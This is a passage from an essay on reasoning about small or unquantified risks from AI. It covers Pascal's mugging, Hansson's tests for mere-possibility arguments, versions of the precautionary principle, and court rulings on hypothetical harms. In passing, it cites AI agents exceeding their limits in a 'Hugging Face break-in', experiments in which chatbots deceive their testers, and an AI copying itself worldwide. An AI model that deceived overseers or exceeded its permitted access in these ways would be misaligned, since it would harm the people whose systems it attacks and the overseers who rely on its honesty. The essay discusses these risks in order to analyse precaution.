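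A simpler rule is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, but which dangers one ignores then depends on how one divides them up. With a cut-off of one in a hundred million, a million independent hazards with a probability of one in a billion each would all be ignored, although together they carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

A few philosophers accept the uncomfortable conclusion. Hayden Wilkinson argued in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that a long series of reasonable-looking exchanges leads to it. In each exchange, a person accepts a slightly lower probability of a benefit in return for a far greater benefit, until she has only a tiny chance of something astronomically good. To avoid this result, she must at some point refuse an exchange that barely lowers the probability, no matter how much larger the benefit is.

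A small probability can still be worth acting on. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million and points out that wearing a seat belt is still sensible. If a serious crash is as bad as losing ten million dollars, its expected cost on one such journey is ten cents, which may be enough to justify a second's effort. Car crashes are common enough for their probability to be estimated from records, whereas the probability in the mugging comes from the victim's inability to rule out what the mugger says.

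Narayanan and Kapoor think that an argument like Pascal's drives some people's conviction that AI risk should be society's top priority. Where it does, the conviction rests on steps 1, 2 and 4 alone, and the same steps would support giving top priority to any other disaster that nobody can rule out, including disasters that the precaution itself might cause. People who put the risk at 10 per cent are not making this argument, and neither is Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger very probable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1 per cent risk would mean an enormous expected loss of life, without counting future generations. The dispute would then return to whether the 1 per cent is justified.

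Yudkowsky has warned against using the mugging as an excuse. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi. As Yudkowsky remembers it, about two years before Fermi oversaw the first nuclear reactor, he said that nuclear energy was fifty years away if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made the figure up. If Fermi had known a rule that one must multiply small probabilities by large effects, he could have escaped it by inventing a smaller probability, such as one in ten thousand. Sceptics about AI can invent a small probability as easily as alarmists can invent a large loss.

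### From "not shown to be likely" to "safe to ignore"

The range from 0 to 0.01 doesn't justify dismissing the danger either. Dismissing it requires a reason to think that its probability is below the threshold, just as acting on it requires a reason to think that the probability is above. People who say we can safely ignore an AI catastrophe because nobody has shown that it is likely make the same mistake in reverse, since the lack of a lower bound on the probability doesn't provide an upper bound.

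Scott Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of making this mistake in the spring of 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He therefore favored responding to predictions of existential risk with "radical agnosticism", which treats all specific scenarios as fairly unlikely. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

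On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarised Cowen's argument as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine", and named it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would feel safe just because they didn't know what to expect. He then tried three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument.

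The first is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander answers that the result depends on which past cases one compares AI with. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. But in about a dozen cases, he says, a more intelligent species wiped out and replaced an earlier human ancestor. His account of human evolution is rough, but he needs it only to show that a different comparison can move the estimated risk from about 0 to about 100 per cent.

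Another version of the argument counts scenarios, so that if the aliens might do any of a hundred things and one of them is killing us, the chance of death is 1 per cent. Alexander replies that anyone could then make the Earth safer by thinking of more scenarios, such as the aliens' religion requiring them to bring us gingerbread. Scenarios are not equally likely, and there is no natural way to count them.

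In the last version, one must assume the probability is zero until someone provides proof. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

These are good answers, but Alexander then makes the opposite mistake. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone might be totally uncertain about each of three statements: AI kills everyone with a virus, AI kills everyone in some other way, and AI kills no one. At most one of them can be true, yet his rule gives them a total probability of 150 per cent. The rule turns ignorance into a large probability, and it fails because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which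 was his objection to counting scenarios. His own estimate of 33 per cent does not rest on this rule; he says he reached it by thinking about the question a great deal.

Alexander's summary is also not quite fair to Cowen, who did not say that everything would be fine. Cowen expected much harmful disruption, though less harm than good. He supported research on aligning AI with human aims and had funded some of it. He also argued that the peaceful and technologically stable period most Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option. If he is right, the danger of developing AI should be compared with the dangers of holding back, such as China developing it first. None of Alexander's three versions includes this comparison.

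Even so, Cowen's agnosticism does not support the conclusions he draws from it. In the comments below the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI*, its author took Cowen to mean that uncertainty counts against any particular risk. It does count against any particular story of catastrophe, but fifty mutually exclusive stories with a probability of 1 per cent each would together give a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another comment points out that radical uncertainty ought to make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic. Cowen also expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad, which is itself a long-term forecast of the kind he says nobody can make.

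For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress was unpredictable, and that some of the people who did predict it are now worried about controlling AI. Their record is some reason to trust them on how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give.

In April 2023 Cowen returned to the subject on Marginal Revolution (2023), the blog he co-writes, and asked whether anyone had published a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. He had asked many people and found none, and he said that Carlsmith's report, among others, did not come close. He thought that if the chance of disaster were 99 per cent, or even 30, it should be possible to model how the parts fit together. He avoided the opposite error by acknowledging that the lack of such a paper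 did not make the claims wrong. It is reasonable to ask people who give high figures for such a model.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had not tried hard enough to put their arguments into formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a key priority, whether they put the probability at 10 per cent or 90. This is a convincing argument for research, which needs few resources compared with the possible loss, so either probability is far higher than needed to justify it. But Ngo assumes that people who find the hypothesis credible will give it a probability of something like 10 per cent, when someone might call it credible and give it one in ten thousand.

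Cowen's position that people should work on alignment but not slow AI down would make sense if the probability of an AI catastrophe were high enough to justify funding research but too low to justify slowing a whole industry. But his radical agnosticism puts no upper bound on that probability, so he can't argue that it is too low. His case has to rest on the claim that slowing down would be useless or more dangerous.

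## When a mere possibility is a reason for precaution

A mere possibility is sometimes reason enough to act, even if nobody can estimate its probability. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) tried to specify when in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, which discusses nanotechnology. Critics of the technology feared self-replicating machines that would replace the human race, while enthusiasts expected it to eradicate major diseases. Nobody knew whether any such device was feasible, so risk analysts had no basis for calculating a probability. Hansson noticed that each side recognized the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

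Both sides relied on what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments, which draw a practical conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have some consequence. They have a negative and a positive form:

- A can lead to B. B should not come about. So A should not come about.
- A can lead to B. B should come about. So A should come about.

An argument from mere possibility can be negative ("AI could kill everyone, so nobody should build it") or positive ("AI could cure cancer, so we should build it as fast as we can"). When someone attacks such an argument, its defender often tries to add a probability. In Hansson's example, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. His friend replies that about half of all smokers die early because of smoking. Nobody could give a comparable figure for self-copying nanomachines,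 so Hansson asked what an argument can achieve without one.

He thinks a mere possibility can sometimes be enough to justify precaution. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. The visitor should obviously put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they may have severe toxic effects that doctors would discover only after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

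Whether a mere possibility justifies precaution depends partly on what one gives up by heeding the warning. The visitor gives up a moment's amusement, and it is hard to see how leaving the trigger alone could hurt anyone, but patients might lose a cure if the research stopped. It also matters whether the harm has a known mechanism. If the warning had been that pulling the trigger could anger a ghost, the visitor would have given up no more by heeding it, but nobody would think it unreasonable to ignore it. Hansson presents the danger from the pistol as a mere possibility, but everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, and people have died from guns they believed to be empty.

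### Hansson's two tests

People can invent as many mere possibility arguments as they like. Almost any action might start a social conflict that ends in war, and so might doing nothing. Hansson sets such possibilities aside as background uncertainty unless there is some reason to think them more credible for one option than for another. He also warns against considering only the possibilities somebody happens to have mentioned, and against selecting those that support what one already believes. His two tests are meant to prevent both mistakes by making people look for opposing possibilities.

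The test of alternative effects is to check whether A could also lead to an opposite effect, B′. The argument against A fails if B′ is at least as plausible as B and bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B. For example, critics of nanotechnology warned that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. Critics may answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and defenders may reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open because his aim was only to make both sides examine their assumptions.

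The test of alternative causes is whether B, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without A. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do this, including those that would be funded if nanotechnology were not. Possible benefits can fail the same test. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater, but so might biotechnology. Until someone can outline how nanotechnology would do it, this possibility is at most a reason to support research in general.

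The tests don't require anyone to measure plausibility. "No less plausible" also covers cases where people can't tell which of two possibilities is more plausible. If the stakes are also equal, the result is a tie. The argument against A then fails, but that doesn't mean A should go ahead.

### "AI could cause extinction, so stop building it"

AI could also prevent human extinction, for example by helping to stop an engineered pandemic or deflect an asteroid. If we know only that AI could cause extinction and that it could prevent it, we can't say which is more plausible, and extinction from a virus is no better than extinction caused by AI. In that case, the argument for stopping fails the test of alternative effects, and so does the argument that we must build AI because it could save us from extinction.

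Specific evidence can break this tie. AI can rescue us only if some other disaster is coming and AI can prevent it. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and expect none to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so a rescue from one of those is not very plausible. We have no such reassurance about engineered pandemics, but AI could help cause them as well as prevent them. A rescue may also not need superintelligence. If specialised programs for designing vaccines would be enough, the danger of a pandemic is a reason to build those programs but, like the hope of cheap fresh water, is not a reason to build superintelligence.

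Another reply to the argument for stopping is that less careful developers would take the lead. The strength of this reply depends on who stops. If one careful company stops and its competitors carry on, extinction by AI may be as plausible as before, or more so. By the test of alternative causes, the argument then gives that company no reason to stop. If every developer stops, no careless developer is left to take the lead, unless someone continues in secret. The argument can therefore support an international treaty even when it gives a single company no reason to stop. It would help to know whether inspectors could detect the training of a very large model, and whether rival countries would let them in. It would also help to know whether the leading company really is more careful, since every company is likely to believe that it is.

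In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz calls symmetry arguments like these weak and preliminary, because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. This has begun to happen for AI. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the bare possibility that AI agents will never exceed their limits no longer offsets the warning that they could. But the break-in does not defeat the symmetry argument about extinction.

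### Five steps

In 2011 Hansson included the tests in a longer procedure. He thought that attempts to predict the effects of new technologies had failed, and that people should study alternative futures instead. The procedure has five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may make some of them more specific and refute others.
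3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are, by asking whether the possible effects are novel, whether they are unlimited in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from different futures, and choose a course of action that would still be defensible.

The criteria in step 4 identify cases where ignorance is especially dangerous. Past experience is a poor guide to something new, an effect without limits leaves no one unharmed to help with the recovery, and a complex system may react to interference in ways no one foresees. An AI system that could copy itself to computers all over the world while running power grids would meet all of these criteria, while a program that sorts a company's invoices meets none. Meeting them is a reason to investigate the AI system first, though it does not make a catastrophe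 probable.

Hansson calls step 5 hypothetical retrospection, which means judging a decision by what people could have known when they made it, not by how it turned out. Suppose governments allow a powerful AI system and it shuts down hospitals. They could perhaps defend their decision if they had tested the system and kept a way to switch it off, but not if they had ignored the danger because nobody had proved it. People who want a ban should likewise imagine an epidemic for which the banned system would have found a treatment, and what they would say to the patients' families.

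### How much evidence the precautionary principle demands

In law and politics, this kind of caution is usually called the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motivation for it is that regulators often ignored early warnings, such as those linking asbestos to lung disease, until someone had proved the link and it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

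The principle has many versions. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that they share a structure: if an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, decision-makers should apply a certain remedy. The table shows the harm, the level of evidence and the remedy for three versions.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Threats of harm to health or the environment | Some causal relationships may not be fully established | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
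| UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science (2005) | Morally unacceptable harm | Scientifically plausible but uncertain | Act to avoid or reduce the harm |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread statement, while the Rio Declaration came out of a United Nations conference. The Rio version is weaker because it only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act. They may still refuse for other reasons, such as cost. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) counts the Wingspread statement among the strong versions, which hold that the mere possibility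 of severe damage justifies measures, whatever they cost and however unlikely the damage is. This seems to go further than the text, which refers only to "some" causal relationships not being fully established, so presumably others are.

None of these formulations specifies the minimum evidence needed. David Resnik's partial answer is that people should take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on precedent, analogy, or how well it fits with what people already know. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, since someone can find a threat plausible and still think it almost certainly won't happen. An attack on a hospital's computers by AI agents is plausible by this standard because such attacks have a precedent, but the six-year-old's hacked Minecraft world is not.

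In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. What they would have to prove depends on what "safely" means. Developers could never refute every bare possibility of catastrophe, so requiring them to do so would make the ban permanent. They could at least try to show that the risk was below a stated level.

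### Choosing the option with the best worst case

Some philosophers interpret the precautionary principle as a decision rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. People can apply the rule without knowing any probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 if things go well and 5 if they go badly. Maximin favours the first option even if things are 99 per cent certain to go well, in which case the second is worth more than twice as much on average.

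Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, they are:

- The decision-makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
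- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The argument for stopping AI development only partly meets these conditions. Extinction is plainly unacceptable. Many people think there is no reliable estimate of its probability, but anyone who trusts a figure of 10 per cent should compare expected losses instead. It is harder to claim that people care little about the gains from AI, since someone with an incurable disease may care about them more than anything else.

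The condition that the outcomes be realistic matters because maximin cannot choose between two options with the same worst case. Without that condition, extinction is the worst case whether people develop AI or stop, since nobody can rule out a pandemic that only AI could have ended. Betz notes that Hansson made a similar point in 1997: under deep uncertainty, the decision depends as much on where one draws the line between the possible and the impossible as on which rule one applies.

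Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can draw this line without using probabilities. Some think that climate models show which futures are "nearer" or "more relevant" without showing how probable they are. Roussos (2022), in *Possibilities in climate science*, argues that no concept of possibility can fit the evidence from the models, come in degrees and support decisions, as they want, without amounting to probability. Katzav still defends possibilities as the better way to represent climate uncertainty. Gardiner's condition may survive even if Roussos is right, because it does not require degrees. Either someone has described a credible mechanism for the catastrophe or no one has. But if there is a credible mechanism on both sides, people need a way to compare the two, and it is hard to see how this could differ much from judging which is more probable.

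People who agree on which outcomes are realistic can still disagree about which option is cautious. In one of Hansson's examples, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save it but will harm the animals that drink the water. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
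| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Hansson regards this as the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, which involves working out how much worse each option is than the best option in each column, then choosing the option whose largest difference is smallest. Adding iron is never more than 5 worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing is 7 worse if the iron would have saved the lake, so under minimax regret the choice is to add it.

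A pause in AI development has the same structure, since it might prevent a catastrophe, prove unnecessary, or fail. If the pause causes a loss of C and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the worst case is L + C with the pause and only L without it. Maximin therefore rules out the pause, along with any other precaution that involves a loss and might fail. Minimax regret recommends the pause whenever L > 2C, however unlikely the pause is to help, so it would also recommend expensive protection against almost any imaginable disaster. In *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016), Hansson warns against decision rules that always exclude some type of information, because what can safely be disregarded varies between decisions. This is a good reason not to use either rule for every decision, and also a reason not to dismiss every danger that hasn't been quantified.

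### Whether the principle forbids its own precautions

A common objection to forbidding an action merely because it could cause a catastrophe is that the same principle would also forbid the precaution. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar argue, for example, that restricting genetically modified crops or nuclear power could leave later generations short of food or energy, and that banning pesticides in poor countries could spread malaria. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could drive the work into secret laboratories, or start a war if one country tried to enforce it on another. The principle would then forbid both building AI and banning it, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

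In 2002, Per Sandin and colleagues argued that a sensible version of the precautionary principle requires more than a mere possibility of harm, and that people should also apply the principle to the precautions it recommends. Daniel Steel made this more exact in a 2014 book by requiring consistency, which means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If a mere possibility is enough evidence, almost every precaution fails this test, because it could possibly cause serious harm too. One then has to require stronger evidence, perhaps a scientifically credible mechanism, and check again. If there is a credible mechanism by which a ban on AI would lead to war, the ban still fails, but compulsory safety testing might pass. When several precautions pass, Steel prefers the less costly ones.

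These replies successfully defend the precautionary principle, but they do so by giving up the idea that a bare possibility is enough to trigger it. Anyone who uses the principle to argue for stopping AI, or who argues that a ban could be catastrophic, must therefore offer more than "nobody can rule it out".

Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* defends precaution in a similar way. He says we have to ask what is cautious on balance, and that staying at home for ever to avoid traffic is not, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. He applies the precautionary principle only to real possibilities of open-ended harm, not to merely logical ones. He also argues that the less people know about the climate, the more urgent it is to act, because a harm that nobody can calculate may be worse than anyone expects, though he accepts that it may also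 be less bad. But he is discussing cases with relatively little to gain and a great deal to lose, and AI may bring very large gains. Knowing less about AI makes it harder to exclude extreme gains as well as extreme losses, so Read's argument supports precaution against AI only if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.

Other defenders of the principle appeal to consent. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar take an example from Petrenko and McArthur, in which a person may be entitled to play Russian roulette with his own head but not with someone else's, even if the chance of killing her is one in many millions. This changes the pistol example, because AI developers would be pointing the pistol at everyone. People may therefore object to a small risk of extinction even if the developers have calculated it correctly. But a rule against ever imposing a tiny risk of death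 on others without their consent would also forbid driving. A ban would also be imposed without the consent of people who would die without treatments developed by AI.

### Furedi's criticism of "possibilistic" thinking

In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, the sociologist Frank Furedi objects to the whole approach. He argues that Western societies used to ask how likely a danger was and now ask what could possibly go wrong, and the answer is always that everything could. People then often treat what could go wrong as likely. Because the worst case seems too terrible to wait for, they also feel entitled to act before they have any evidence.

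Furedi's main example is the invasion of Iraq. In 2002 a reporter asked the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that the absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. President George W. Bush said that America could not wait for "the final proof". Furedi compares their reasoning with the language of European environmental policy, where a commissioner said that someone who smells smoke does not wait for the house to burn down. The precaution in Iraq was a war, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles of such weapons. The test of alternative effects would have been useful here, because an invasion could also make terrorism worse. Jessica Stern, whom Furedi cites, thinks that the invasion made the world more dangerous.

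Furedi's other main example, the millennium bug, is less convincing. He has good reason to criticise the preachers he quotes, who expected computer failures on 1 January 2000 to bring financial collapse and the rule of the Antichrist. But engineers had evidence of a specific mechanism. Programs that stored only the last two digits of the year would mistake 2000 for 1900, and engineers could find this fault by testing. The day passed quietly, but that does not show that the repairs were unnecessary.

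The American sociologist Lee Clarke, whom Furedi quotes critically, recommends thinking about worst cases. Clarke says that risks look safe if we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, and he believes that nuclear accidents and global warming require us to prepare for events that would overwhelm us. The history of nuclear power supports him to some extent. According to Hansson, an influential 1975 report predicted damage to a reactor's core once in 20,000 years of operation. After about 15,000 years of operation, added up over all reactors, there had been ten such accidents, or one in every 1,500 years, which is about thirteen times the predicted rate.

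Clarke's case is stronger when the harm would be ruinous and irreversible. After a reactor accident, engineers can correct their estimates and improve the next reactor, but after human extinction nobody could correct anything. So it is reasonable to look for the worst cases in advance and ask how to prevent them. But Furedi is right that imagining a catastrophe does not make it likely, and that a measure taken against the worst case can itself be disastrous.

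### Why cheap, reversible measures need less evidence

How much an unnecessary precaution matters depends on what it costs and whether people can undo it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a year and prevents a loss of 10,000 units, and a study will show in two years whether the danger is real. If governments can lift the precaution after a reassuring result, a false alarm costs 2 units. If the precaution has to stay in place for fifty years whatever the study shows, a false alarm costs 50. The action threshold is therefore about 0.0002 if governments can lift the precaution and 0.005, or 25 times as high, if they can't.

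Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were a comparatively small burden and the company could remove them, so uncertainty about the model's abilities was enough to justify them. The same uncertainty would not have justified a permanent worldwide ban on such models, which would be a far greater burden and would end much of the research that might show the ban to be unnecessary.

Precautions are sometimes less reversible than they look. A company that pauses for a year can start work again afterwards, but it may have lost its lead and its best engineers for good. Some steps in AI development are also irreversible. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies other people have made. If it first waits six months for more tests, it can still publish the weights afterwards. Justifying the delay therefore takes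 much less evidence than justifying a ban on publishing, but it still takes some, because researchers and businesses would have to do without the model in the meantime.

A series of reversible steps may also become irreversible. A hospital that lets an AI system take over one task can easily take it back, but if it hands over one task after another for ten years, it may have nobody left who knows how to do them. Slippery slope arguments are arguments against a harmless first step because of where it may lead, and people often dismiss them as fallacies. Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends a precautionary form of them. For the hospital, keeping some staff in practice would be enough, which is cheap and can be justified without showing that the system is likely to fail.

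Lasting measures based on the view that AI risk is low need strong evidence too. In 2025 the US Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a bill. The ban would have kept states from taking even cheap, reversible precautions, and "AI could turn out to be harmless" would not have been a good enough reason for it.

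## What courts and AI laws require beyond a hypothetical risk

Governments often restrict a product because they think it could do harm, and citizens sometimes sue a government for not restricting one. Courts then have to decide whether being unable to rule out harm is reason enough to act. Judges in several legal systems have held that it is not, although they have also refused to require proof that the harm will occur.

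### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle that farmers had treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. The WTO's agreement on food safety lets a country choose its level of protection but requires it to base each measure on an assessment of the risks. The Europeans argued that hormone residues in meat could cause cancer. The WTO's Appellate Body, which ruled in 1998, therefore had to decide what counts as a risk.

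The agreement defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential" for harm. The panel that first heard the case treated this as meaning "probability". The Appellate Body disagreed, citing a dictionary to show that "potential" refers to possibility, while "probability" implies a higher degree of it. It added that a country need not show that a risk reaches any minimum size. These findings seem to favour claims of bare possibility, but the Appellate Body also held that theoretical uncertainty is not the kind of risk the agreement covers. Such uncertainty always remains, because science can never provide certainty that a substance will not harm anyone some day.

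The ban failed because the evidence concerned the wrong danger. The Europeans relied on studies of whether such hormones can cause cancer in general. The studies that examined their use for fattening cattle had found them safe, mostly on the assumption that farmers followed good practice. One scientist, Dr Lucier, did estimate that of every million women, one would get breast cancer from eating the meat. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cases in the European Union, but it gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not based it on studies of his own into the residues. (It had multiplied by the whole population of 371 million. Lucier was counting women only, so the figure should be about half that.)

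So the problem with the estimate was its weak support, not its small size. By the same reasoning, experiments in which chatbots deceive their testers would not justify banning imports of software that reads X-rays. That software's good safety record also would not show that the chatbots are safe.

The ruling is generous in two ways to people who warn of a danger. A government may sometimes follow a minority of qualified scientists instead of the mainstream, especially if lives are at stake. It may also take account of people who break the rules, such as farmers who misuse the hormones, because what matters is the risk in the real world. The Europeans lost on this point too, because they had not properly assessed the risk of misuse.

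### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. One of them was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Many scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to humans, and that related medicines would then stop working against dangerous infections. According to the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health* judgment (2002), both sides agreed that scientists had not established that the risk was real or how serious it was.

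Pfizer argued that the authorities should have to show that the harm was probable. It accused them of setting a "zero risk" test that no company could pass, since nobody can prove conclusively that a chemical or a medicine will never endanger public health. Pfizer said such a test would soon halt innovation.

The court accepted part of this argument. In its press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the court said that authorities cannot aim at zero risk and that a risk involves "some probability" of harm. It ruled that a ban cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a note in the German Law Journal. But it also held that authorities need not wait for conclusive evidence, and it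 upheld the ban.

They did so even though the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk from virginiamycin and had not advised a ban. In the judges' view, the decision belonged to politicians, who could depart from the scientists' advice only after examining all the evidence carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning. The Council had not consulted the committee at all about bacitracin zinc, another of the antibiotics, but the court allowed this because there was already research on other antibiotics of the same class.

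The court put no number on "some probability", so it was strict about the kind of evidence but lenient about the amount. A warning with no evidence behind it would fail this test, but a warning that AI could help novices make biological weapons might well pass, because the mechanism is plausible and researchers have studied it, although their results are inconclusive.

At an earlier stage of the dispute, in 1999, Pfizer and another manufacturer, Alpharma, asked for the ban to be suspended until the final judgment. According to a Court of Justice press release, the judge refused because increased resistance in human medicine "cannot therefore be ruled out" and would have very serious consequences. He was deciding only whether to suspend the ban until then. It is reasonable to give such a danger more weight at that stage, because a later judgment could lift the ban but could not undo resistance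 that had already spread.

### Benzene at work

Benzene, an industrial solvent, causes cancer at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court considered whether evidence about high exposures could justify so strict a limit on low ones, and struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a free-market legal group, quotes the requirement.

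Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour as significant. OSHA could make cautious assumptions, but it had to show that, more likely than not, a significant risk existed.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that the Court's test made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Later events lend his objection some support, because the test delayed by seven years a rule that turned out to be justified. OSHA collected more evidence and imposed the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It estimated that the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths among every 1,000 people exposed at that level throughout their working lives.

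### The collider in the German Constitutional Court

Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), considered a case that, unlike these, was about the end of the world. A German woman living in Zurich feared that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years. She wanted the German government to use its influence at CERN, which runs the collider, to limit the machine's energy to a level that older accelerators had already used. The limit was to last at least until somebody had refuted the warning empirically.

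The judges' general principles were more favourable to her than the outcome suggests. They held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, as with the action threshold C / L. If the harm would be "apocalyptic", it has to be excluded for practical purposes under current science. The state must take precautions even if experts are only discussing a comprehensible way the catastrophe could happen, or cannot completely exclude one. So "cannot rule it out" can oblige a government to act, provided that the people who can't rule it out are experts reasoning from established science. Any further doubts are part of a residual risk that all citizens have to bear because human knowledge is limited.

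Her complaint failed because she had not explained coherently how the collider could cause the disaster. A complainant must also respond, at an adequate technical level, to attempts to refute the explanation. It cannot rest on a general distrust of the laws of physics, or on ideas that nobody has published or even outlined, such as the "atto-quasar" she mentioned. It also cannot be a causal story made up for the occasion that nobody can test independently. She could not meet the requirement by calling on the state to refute her. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models.

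The judges refused to relax these requirements for larger harms, even the destruction of the Earth, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by warning of a large enough catastrophe. Requiring a coherent mechanism regardless of the size of the harm also blocks the stranger's argument in Pascal's mugging, because naming a bigger loss doesn't explain how it would happen.

The court required the German claimant only to explain how the collider might end the world, not to prove that it would, though the headline *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) may have suggested otherwise to readers. An American lawsuit against the collider also failed. In *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, Zyga (2010) reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm", and that the United States did not control the machine anyway.

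The German judges contrasted the collider with nuclear power stations, on which their court had ruled in the 1970s. In the nuclear cases, everyone agreed that radioactivity can kill and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it, whereas the government denied that the collider posed any danger.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can attack real computer systems, so a complaint about such attacks would resemble the reactor cases. Whether AI could cause extinction is disputed, as the danger from black holes was, but scientific opinion is much less one-sided. Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers take the danger seriously, and some have described how it might come about. A complainant who relied on them would probably find it easier to show a coherent danger than the woman from Zurich did. The new complaint could still fail, because the judges left it to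 the government to weigh conflicting scientific opinions.

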